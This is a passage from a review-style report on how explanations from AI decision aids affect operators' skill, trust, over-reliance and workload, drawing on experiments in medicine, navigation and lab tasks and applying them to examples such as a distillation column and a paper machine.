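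The same radiologist wanted to know when a scan's quality might limit the AI's performance or when the data did not match its training. An experienced person can therefore want fewer reasons for the output and more information about the system's limits. On the distillation column, an explanation for such a person might leave out why toluene needs more steam and mention that the feed analyser is overdue for calibration.

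The paper's evidence on trainees is thin. It bases its claims about their needs mainly on the radiologist's opinion and one physician's memory of her own training, when the tools were too opaque to learn from. She learned to use them only after developing her judgement in other ways.

The explanations people needed also depended on who had to answer for the decision. Bank employees who had to explain an automated system's loan refusals wanted reasons they could pass on to customers. More experience would not have removed that need. Similarly, a shift leader who stops a production line on an AI's advice might be satisfied with a one-line alarm but need a fuller reason to give the plant manager.

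### Does repeated use teach or deskill?

An operator who has seen the same low-vacuum alarm 30 times needs less detail than on the first day. But familiarity can lead to complacency, and an operator who no longer works out the cause gets less practice at doing so. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that when advice is usually right, following it is rational in each decision but removes the practice that builds expertise.

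*The Capability Transfer* also describes an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically. People suspended judgement instead of committing to an answer 35 per cent of the time without AI, but 1 per cent of the time with it. Incentives for accuracy raised the rate, but it stayed far below the level without AI. However, the researchers chose questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the result may not carry over to a plant's well-tested system.

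The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that only 19 doctors took part. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

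*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure, λ<sub>t</sub>, of how using AI changes people's skill. It is the quality of their unaided decisions after a period of AI use, minus the quality their decisions would have had at the same time if they had never used the AI. A negative value means they have lost skill, and a positive value means they have gained it. To estimate it, researchers need a comparable group that works without AI throughout. Comparing the same people before and after AI use is not enough, because patients, workloads and experience also change over time.

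*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) included such groups and found a gain. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans learned to diagnose lung cancer. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop, each judged 30 CT scans. The AI outlined the suspicious spot and gave its volume, other measurements and a probability of cancer. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

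In one experiment, a group classified 15 scans with the AI and then 15 without it. On the second 15, they were right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for people who had worked without AI throughout. While they had the AI, they disagreed with 76 per cent of its wrong classifications but only 14 per cent of its correct ones, so they were not simply copying its answers.

The explanation's contribution is less clear. Another group trained with a display that showed only the outlined spot and the probability, and later scored 82.4 per cent without AI, 4.7 points above the control group. He and colleagues suggest that leaving out the measurements weakened the learning effect, but in their other experiment, training with the full display raised unaided accuracy by only 3.2 points. The two figures come from different participants and different numbers of scans, so they can't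 show which display teaches more. The measurements may have helped people judge their own performance, since training with the full display brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while training with the reduced display did not.

There is better evidence that the type of explanation matters. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary explanations, which justified the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which explained how that choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. The contrastive explanations improved people's independent decisions more, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI.

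An ordinary explanation for the distillation column might read, "Reduce steam, because the pressure difference is high." A contrastive one would address the operator's likely mistake of adding steam, "Falling purity often means more toluene in the feed, and then more steam helps. Here the pressure difference has jumped to 35 kilopascals, so the column is probably flooding and more steam would make it worse." A beginner can learn to tell the two faults apart from the longer message, but an experienced operator who would not have made the mistake gains nothing from it.

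Whether people learn or lose skill seems to depend largely on how much of the thinking they still do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after it was removed, though this may be partly because weaker solvers asked more often. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), practising writing with AI improved people's unaided writing a day later. The trainees in the hospital experiments could still see the scan and had to reach their own diagnosis, and the best performers won money. An operator who only presses "approve" has far less opportunity to learn, even if the explanation is good.

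None of these experiments took place in a plant, and they measured learning over only hours or days. Still, a plant can take some precautions with little effort. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, the remedy for a fading skill is in principle simply to bring back the practice that the AI displaced. Inspectors could judge some boards without the score, and column operators could diagnose simulated faults by hand. Giving people feedback on how they use the AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), such feedback made people less likely to leave the answer to the AI, but getting them to outperform people who had never had AI remained a challenge.

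AI can also reduce how much operators learn from colleagues. Lee and colleagues found that when a system took over assigning tasks, workers had fewer conversations with the managers and peers who had previously helped them learn the job. A new operator who gets every answer from a screen may never hear an experienced colleague explain why the column behaves differently in winter.

### An expert facing an unfamiliar fault

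Giving novices more explanation and experts less fails when an expert meets something new. Suppose the benzene from the column becomes less pure although the feed and the pressure difference are normal. The veteran has seen a hundred such drops in purity, nearly all caused by the feed, and is inclined to add steam. This time the condenser is leaking cooling water into the benzene.

Experts usually prefer a short alert, such as "Probable condenser leak", but it would be easy to dismiss here. The operator needs the evidence (water is collecting in the tank below the condenser), the reason the usual explanation doesn't fit (the feed is unchanged), and a way to check (draining the water and seeing whether it returns).

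This fits the theory behind expertise reversal. According to Kalyuga, people work best when they rely on their own knowledge for the familiar parts of a task and get direct guidance on the unfamiliar ones. He also warns that people tend to fall back on well-established ideas, even wrong ones, because this takes less effort than a new search. Experts have more of these ideas.

Complexity can have the same effect as novelty. In another experiment in Kalyuga's review, school students used a simulation of how gases behave. When they had to consider two quantities at a time, added pictures helped those with little knowledge and hindered the others. With three quantities at once, the pictures helped both groups.

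A fault that a veteran operator has never seen is often missing from the AI's training data too. If that data contains no condenser leaks, the model may attribute a leak to the feed with high confidence, just as the operator would. The alarm should therefore show how many similar cases were in the training data, particularly when the operator might otherwise take the model's diagnosis as confirmation of their own.

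### A novice with a bad explanation

A detailed explanation helps novices only if it is correct, and they are the least able to judge whether it is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with AI support, especially non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task when they later did it alone.

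The AI might blame toluene in the feed and recommend more steam when the column is in fact flooding. An experienced operator looks at the pressure difference and rejects the advice. A new operator reads a clear account of how toluene lowers purity, then adds steam, which makes the flooding worse. They may also remember the explanation and apply it next time without the AI. A longer explanation would only have made the wrong answer more convincing.

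Beginners should still get explanations, since they may also benefit from them most. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that they did in decisions about tutoring, but it also found both over-reliance and under-reliance. A new column operator would be safer with a short explanation and a check that doesn't depend on the AI being right: "Before adding steam, read the pressure difference. If it is above 32 kilopascals, leave the steam alone and call the shift leader."

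The trainees at the Chinese hospital could reject most of the AI's wrong classifications after less than an hour and a half of teaching, because they had learned what to look for and could see the scan. For a new operator, an hour in the simulator learning to recognise a flooding column may help more than several extra lines of explanation in every alarm.

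## When do explanations make operators trust AI too much or too little?

Operators can trust AI too much when an explanation makes its advice more convincing without making it easier to check. They can trust it too little when the reasons given look irrelevant, and operators who have experienced many false alarms may not read the explanation at all. In experiments, fuller explanations mostly led people to accept correct advice more often and did much less to help them reject wrong advice. Nearly all of these experiments took place outside industry, with students or online participants.

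### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguish misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it carelessly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. When automation gives advice, people misuse it by relying too much on the advice and disuse it by disregarding the advice.

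Operators have trusted automation too much in some cases and too little in others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. But trust that is right on average can still cause mistakes. Suppose an AI system used on a distillation column is right 95 per cent of the time in normal operation but only 50 per cent of the time during maintenance. An operator who trusts it equally in both situations will rely on it too much during maintenance.

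Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Resolution means trust changes noticeably when the system's capability changes. Specificity means trust applies to a particular function or moment, not just to the system as a whole. A useful explanation would help the column operator tell maintenance from normal operation. An explanation that raised trust equally in both would make the problem worse.

Trust can rest on a system's performance (how well it has worked), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these is more stable than trust based on only one. An explanation of a single output gives operators information mostly about process, whereas a parallel trial like the one suggested at Infineon gives them information about performance.

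### Why people accept explanations without checking them

Explanations may lead operators to trust AI too much partly because they seem to show competence. An operator may reasonably assume that a system that can give reasons has good ones. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites a study in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

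Checking an AI's explanation also takes effort, and Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the benefit of catching a mistake. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as estimating the total without help, so it made sense to skip the check.

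Wrong advice can also come with a plausible explanation. Suppose the vacuum gauge on a paper machine fails and reads 45 kilopascals when the real vacuum is 60. The alarm message lists low vacuum as the cause, a weak sheet as the result and slowing the machine as the remedy. Each step follows logically from the false reading. The operator could discover the error by checking the sheet's moisture, which is normal, but nothing in the message suggests doing so.

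Gaole He's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), concludes from a series of experiments that explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to over-reliance. People feel they understand why the system gave its advice, so they see no need to check it.

The mere presence of an explanation doesn't always raise trust. In one experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who received a tedious written explanation followed wrong advice about as often as people who received none.

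### Why people reject good advice

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. When a fault is rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the paper machine's running time is divided into 20-minute periods, and a web break follows one in every 200. The alarm catches 90 per cent of the breaks and goes off by mistake in 5 per cent of the other periods. Four weeks contain about 2,000 periods and ten breaks. The alarm catches nine of the breaks and gives about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real.

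An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 11 times out of 12. This would still be a bad policy if a break costs much more than 12 checks, but the habit is easy to understand. Explaining each alarm in more detail would not change the proportion that are false. The plant could raise the alarm threshold and accept missing some breaks, or give the operator a quick way to sort the alarms, such as a second reading to compare.

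Unfamiliar reasons can have a similar effect. According to Lee and See, operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its method and the method seems right for the situation. A reason that looks irrelevant therefore makes them less likely to trust the advice, even if the advice is correct. At the copper mine, the forecasting model used the day of the month as an input. This might be useful if, say, ore from a different pit arrives on fixed dates, but it could look arbitrary to an operator. The explanation "Ore from the north pit is due today" would be easier to accept and check, provided engineers have confirmed the connection.

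People also reject advice because they overrate themselves. Research by He found that people can rely too much on an AI when they misjudge its competence, and can disregard it when they misjudge their own. Explaining the AI's output doesn't correct an operator's view of their own ability, but a record of the operator's and the AI's past decisions might.

### Counting both kinds of error

Researchers measure disregard and over-reliance with two separate rates. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and it falls when they disregard the AI. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they refuse, and it falls when they rely on the AI too much.

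Suppose an operator gets 100 recommendations with a short explanation and 100 similar ones with a fuller explanation. In each set, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. There are only two options each time, so refusing wrong advice always leads to the right decision. The results (invented) are as follows:

| | Short explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 (80%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |
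| Wrong advice refused | 15 of 25 (60%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.68 |

The operator makes nine more correct decisions with the fuller explanation, but also accepts 11 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10. Over-reliance grows slightly, even though the overall result is much better.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish right from wrong advice from how ready they are to agree. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that people accept, then:

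d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. With the short explanation, H is 80 per cent and F is 40 per cent, which gives z values of 0.84 and −0.25 and a sensitivity of about 1.10. A sensitivity of zero means the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the operator is biased towards agreeing.

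In this example, the operator has become better at telling good advice from bad and also more inclined to agree. The operator rejects ten fewer pieces of good advice and accepts one more piece of bad advice, so the plant is worse off only if accepting a piece of bad advice does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a piece of good advice. That could be true on the distillation column if rejecting good advice means an hour of impure benzene but accepting bad advice floods the column.

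### What the operator would have done alone

An operator who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, researchers ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on this method:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the advice.
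- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps their own answer.

The 100 recommendations from the example might break down like this:

| Operator's first decision | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end, short explanation | Right in the end, fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 55 |
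| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the fuller explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 25 per cent (5 of 20) to 75 per cent (15 of 20). Relative self-reliance falls from 100 to 93 per cent (14 of 15) because the explanation misleads the operator once. The operator also accepts wrong advice in ten other cases, but there it matches a mistake they had already made. To prevent those errors, an explanation would have to include evidence that contradicts both the operator's judgement and the AI's advice, such as the normal moisture reading on the paper machine.

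These measures need a lot of data. Relative self-reliance depends on only 15 cases here, so a single decision changes it by almost seven percentage points, and a more accurate AI would leave even fewer cases. Asking people for a first decision may also change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this method, so they may understate over-reliance on a screen that shows the advice immediately. Twenty of the 22 also used novices as participants.

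### Transparency in a vehicle-management task

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured how often 131 students in Australia accepted a decision aid's correct advice (hits) and rejected its wrong advice (correct rejections). The students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a robot boat, to send on each of 200 missions. They had to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain. The aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice, and then learned whether they were right.

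Each student did half the missions with low transparency and half with high. With low transparency, the display showed how much weight the aid gave to each criterion. With high transparency, it also showed how the aid had calculated each score and which conditions it had included. This corresponds to all three levels of the SAT model. Students with the high-transparency display could in principle see every mistake, as either a missing condition or a wrong number.

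High transparency raised the hit rate from 86 to 91 per cent, but the correct rejection rate hardly changed, at 72 and 73 per cent. (A *Correction* (2025) notes that one table in the original paper swapped the two hit rates.) In 100 missions, students accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations, but still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and the bias towards agreeing grew from −0.25 to −0.39.

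The students also decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload and more trust. They took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision, less than half the time available, so time pressure probably doesn't explain why they missed visible mistakes. They may have used the display mainly to reassure themselves.

The aid seems to have improved students' choices only when it included the extra information. On 20 practice missions without the aid, students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. With the aid, the published rates imply 82.5 per cent at low transparency and 86.5 per cent at high transparency. The practice missions are only a rough baseline, because students may have improved later.

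Tatasciore and colleagues also review earlier experiments with similar tasks, which had less favourable results. In two, by members of the same group, transparency again helped people accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and less able to tell it from correct advice.

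In another of these studies, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), participants knew in advance how reliable the aid would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. They may have looked less closely when they expected the aid to be right. If operators behave the same way, transparency will be least effective at exposing the rare mistakes of the well-tested systems most plants want to install.

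These were all laboratory tasks from defence research. The Siemens heatmap, by contrast, seemed to help with wrong predictions as well as correct ones, perhaps because a highlighted spot is easier to check than a calculation.

### Why confidence labels did not help

About half of the students also saw a label saying that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these meant a 90 and a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. But students with labels did no better than those without, and the labels did not make the high-transparency display more useful.

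When the aid was labelled highly confident, students accepted 91 per cent of its correct advice and refused 64 per cent of its wrong advice. When it was labelled only somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent of the correct advice and refused 74 per cent of the wrong advice, and they took longer to decide. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Over all the missions, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

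Confidence information worked better in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, in which a system advised pilots on how to respond to ice on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some said they rejected all low-confidence advice. They missed the cases where it was correct, but this was a good strategy overall because low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. With the students' aid, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so rejecting all of it would have been a mistake.

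A label is therefore most useful when it leads to a different action. The column's AI could prompt for a laboratory sample whenever its confidence is below 70 per cent, which is more helpful than just showing 65 per cent. The label is most dangerous when the AI gives wrong advice with high confidence, as it might for a condenser leak that its training data did not include. The students were worst at refusing this kind of advice.

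### Chat or dashboard?

The form of an explanation can affect how much people rely on an AI, even when the underlying information is the same. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI's verdict was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether its verdict was right.

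A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with feature-importance scores, counterfactuals, general trends and a what-if tool. The rest could ask about the same material in a chat with a language model, which ran the analyses and summarised the results. Everyone made a decision before and after using the display.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
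| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but participants became much less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. With the chat, they kept it only 11 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the AI on every alert would have been right 70 per cent of the time, so the participants' judgement added very little to the AI's verdicts in either group.

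Participants rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.1 against 3.9) and trusted the two about equally. A designer could not have detected the difference in self-reliance from either rating. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chat turned the evidence into a smooth story, while the dashboard left people closer to the raw data. The thesis by He also reports signs that a chat interface can give people an illusion of understanding.

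The comparison between chat and dashboard is uncertain. Each group had only 19 people and six wrong verdicts, and self-reliance counts only the cases among those six that a person had first judged correctly. The reported tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't show whether the chat was reliably worse than the dashboard. The test statistic for self-reliance is 38, while the published averages and spreads suggest roughly 11 for 57 people, so the analysis may have treated several measurements per person as independent. The overall difference among the three groups would probably be significant either way.

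Nobody has repeated this comparison in a plant. Until someone does, a chat assistant for maintenance should probably show the readings next to its summary. If it attributes a vibration alarm to a worn bearing, the technician should see the vibration curve without asking. Industrial decision-makers reported a lower workload with a chat, but this may be partly because they checked less.

### Making people think first

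One remedy is to interrupt the habit of accepting advice at once. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation have long used them as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues tested three for AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some people made their own decision before seeing the advice and could then change their decision. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

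The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates but taste similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw the advice and explanation immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had a forcing function. The three forcing-function designs worked about equally well.

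People with a forcing function still relied on the AI much too often. For the same meals, they found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI and 8 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately. Overall accuracy did not improve. The published averages imply that people with a forcing function also lost some good advice, finding the ingredient about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72 when the AI was right.

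Participants found the system more complex with a forcing function. The benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most need a push to think may benefit least. People who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user complaints are not a good reason to remove a forcing function.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved reliance, while example-based explanations, feature-based explanations and displays of uncertainty had no clear effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that forcing can worsen over-reliance, and mentions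 alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too many interruptions can increase mental load and reduce performance.

Evidence on long-term use is also limited. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most tests lasted a single session. An operator who has to answer the same question 20 times a shift may soon start answering without thinking.

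Partial explanations, a milder form of the same idea, show only part of the AI's reasoning and leave people to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and Tag tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the effect depended on people's need for cognition and the task's difficulty. *AI Watchdog*, probably referring to these experiments, adds that partial solutions worked better than no explanation but less well than complete ones. If so, there is little reason to hide part of an explanation that people could use to check the advice.

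In a plant, forcing functions suit slow and important decisions. The column's AI could ask the operator whether the cause is a feed change or flooding before it shows its diagnosis. Answering would take perhaps 30 seconds, which matters little when the purity needs an hour to recover. An inspector with ten seconds per board can't wait 30 seconds for a score. But inspectors could judge one board in 50 before they see the score, and the plant could use their answers to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

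### Making mistakes easier to spot

The other approach is to make checking so easy that people do it without being forced. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

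In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy. Solving such a maze without help takes a long time, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people had to trace it themselves, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation.

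Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried a version that changed the colour of the route after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw it. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice. An operator has more at stake than an online participant and may check more carefully, but also has other work to do at the same time.

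The researchers designed the maze explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In a plant, a real model can give wrong advice with an explanation that contains no obvious error, like the one based on the broken vacuum gauge. Changing the route's colour also required software that knew where the walls were, and that software could have stopped the AI from suggesting the route.

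Plants have some ways to check an AI's advice, such as engineering limits and redundant sensors. On a distillation column, ordinary software could compare each recommendation with the pressure difference and show any conflict in red: "The AI recommends more steam, but the pressure difference is 35 kilopascals (limit 32)." On a paper machine, it could show a normal sheet moisture reading next to a low vacuum reading. The operator would then see the contradiction without searching for it. These checks only find mistakes that engineers have thought of, and they need thresholds that don't produce another stream of false alarms.

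## How much workload does a deeper explanation add?

A deeper explanation often takes longer to read, but in most experiments people did not rate their work as more demanding. It can save effort if it replaces a search the operator would otherwise have made. The drawbacks are clearest when the task is already easy, when the explanation draws attention away from the process, or when other alarms are waiting. Most of this evidence comes from military simulations, ship navigation and medicine. The 2026 production-line study described below had only three participants.

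### What the measures capture and miss

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine the ratings into one score from 0 to 100, which can hide a change in just one of them. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with an algorithm that proposes which settings to try next. With a visual explanation, their average rating for mental demand fell from 66 to 60 and for effort from 67 to 57, while explanations had no significant effect on the combined score. (Some of the drop may be due to practice, since the ratings without explanations served as the baseline.)

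Response time is hard to interpret, although it is easy to record. An operator who takes ten seconds longer may be confused by the explanation or may be using it to check the advice. A faster decision may mean that the explanation helped or that the operator stopped checking the advice.

In a secondary-task test, the operator does the main job along with a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower presses suggest that the main job leaves less attention for the second task. The result depends on which second task is used, because reading competes more with watching for a light than with listening for a tone. A plant can't safely add such a test to a live control room, but it could use a duty that operators already have, such as acknowledging low-priority alarms, as the second task.

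| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the task felt | Short peaks, and anything people overlooked without noticing |
| Response time | How long a decision took | Whether people spent the time checking or puzzling |
| Secondary task | How much attention was left over | Load on abilities that the second task doesn't use |
| Eye tracking | Where people looked, and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |

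Operators can report the same workload even when their work gets worse, so a designer who relies only on a questionnaire can miss the harm. In the third nuclear experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, separate displays of the agent's activity made no difference to crews' reported workload, but crews with these displays noticed fewer process deviations and made fewer checks.

People perform best at a moderate workload and make more mistakes when they are bored or overloaded, according to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, so a lower workload score is not always better. An explanation that takes some thought may do no harm to an operator who has watched a steady distillation column for six hours.

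### The review of 17 studies

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews the broadest evidence on transparency and workload. It screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experimental studies from safety-critical fields. About half were military, and only one, by Skraaning and Jamieson, took place in a process industry. Each study compared displays that differed in how much they showed about what an automated system was doing and why.

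The results differed with the person's role:

| What people did | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected proposals | 6 | No change found | Mostly more accurate, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervised and stepped in | 5 | Often lower, but higher in one study | Often better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment |
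| Only watched | 6 | Mixed | Too little data |

Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. In one, people watched a robotic member of a military squad, and their eyes rested longer on the display when it contained more symbols. That may indicate extra mental work, though another eye-tracking study found no such effect.

In the other study, people supervised a simple robot and gave higher NASA-TLX ratings when the robot gave them more information. Most of the increase was in the rating for physical demand, even though the task was done at a screen. The researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

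Several studies found that deeper explanations reduced workload. In the first two nuclear experiments, licensed operators rated their tasks as less complex when they could see what the automatic controllers and interlocks were doing. People who managed several drones reported less workload when each drone showed what it could do.

This is fairly good evidence that transparency does not routinely overload people. It is weaker evidence that transparency adds no workload, because the studies reported their statistics too differently for a meta-analysis, and van de Merwe and colleagues could only compare the direction of the results. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

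A small study can easily miss a real increase in workload, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest one. Workload ratings vary a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 25 points or more in the study of the optimisation algorithm. With that much variation, researchers comparing two separate groups need almost 400 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. They need far fewer if everyone tries both displays.

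### Ship navigators took longer but felt no busier

Van de Merwe and his colleagues then tested transparency with professionals in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). They asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that steers a vessel clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

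More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic was normally harder for them to understand, but transparency removed the added difficulty. However, they took longer to understand the system's decision and plan when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with such displays where time is critical.

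The two results are compatible. People who can take a few more seconds may absorb extra information without feeling busier, so the explanation adds time without raising their workload ratings. Those seconds hardly matter on a ship with ten minutes to avoid a collision, but an inspector with ten seconds per circuit board could not spare them.

Good preparation may also have kept the workload down. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed to make decisions, using the same goal-directed task analysis that Sanneman and Shah recommend. They then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. A plant that simply added every available feature-importance score to a screen could not expect the same result.

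### Evidence of overload

However, showing several types of explanation at once increased people's cognitive load in one study and slowed them down in another, according to Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026). Their review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, covered 33 papers published since 2023, of which 20 dealt with explanations.

Both studies are by the same three researchers in Japan, so neither independently confirms the other. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada's *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* describes the group's related work, which started from the concern that too much explanation could overload people and distort their trust. In a simple visual task, people did better when they saw only the AI's result than when they also saw several explanations, which add little when the answer is easy to see. But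 in a complex visual search, an easily readable heatmap increased their trust.

Too much information can also harm performance without people reporting a higher workload. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five early military studies for the Australian defence department. Transparency generally left response times and workload ratings unchanged, and information about the agent's reasoning helped performance. But some participants did worse when they received even more information. The five studies probably overlap with those in the later review, so they add more detail than new evidence.

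The layout of an explanation can matter as well as its length. In Chu, Chen and colleagues' *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 Chinese doctors each diagnosed 40 simulated lung patients with help from a chatbot. The chatbot explained its diagnoses in four formats, which organised the information differently but added no diagnostic evidence.

| Format | Workload rating | Time with a more reliable AI | Time with a less reliable AI |
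|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.9 | 79 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Table | 7.3 | 85 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 7.9 | 87 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Flowchart | 8.4 | 99 seconds | 113 seconds |

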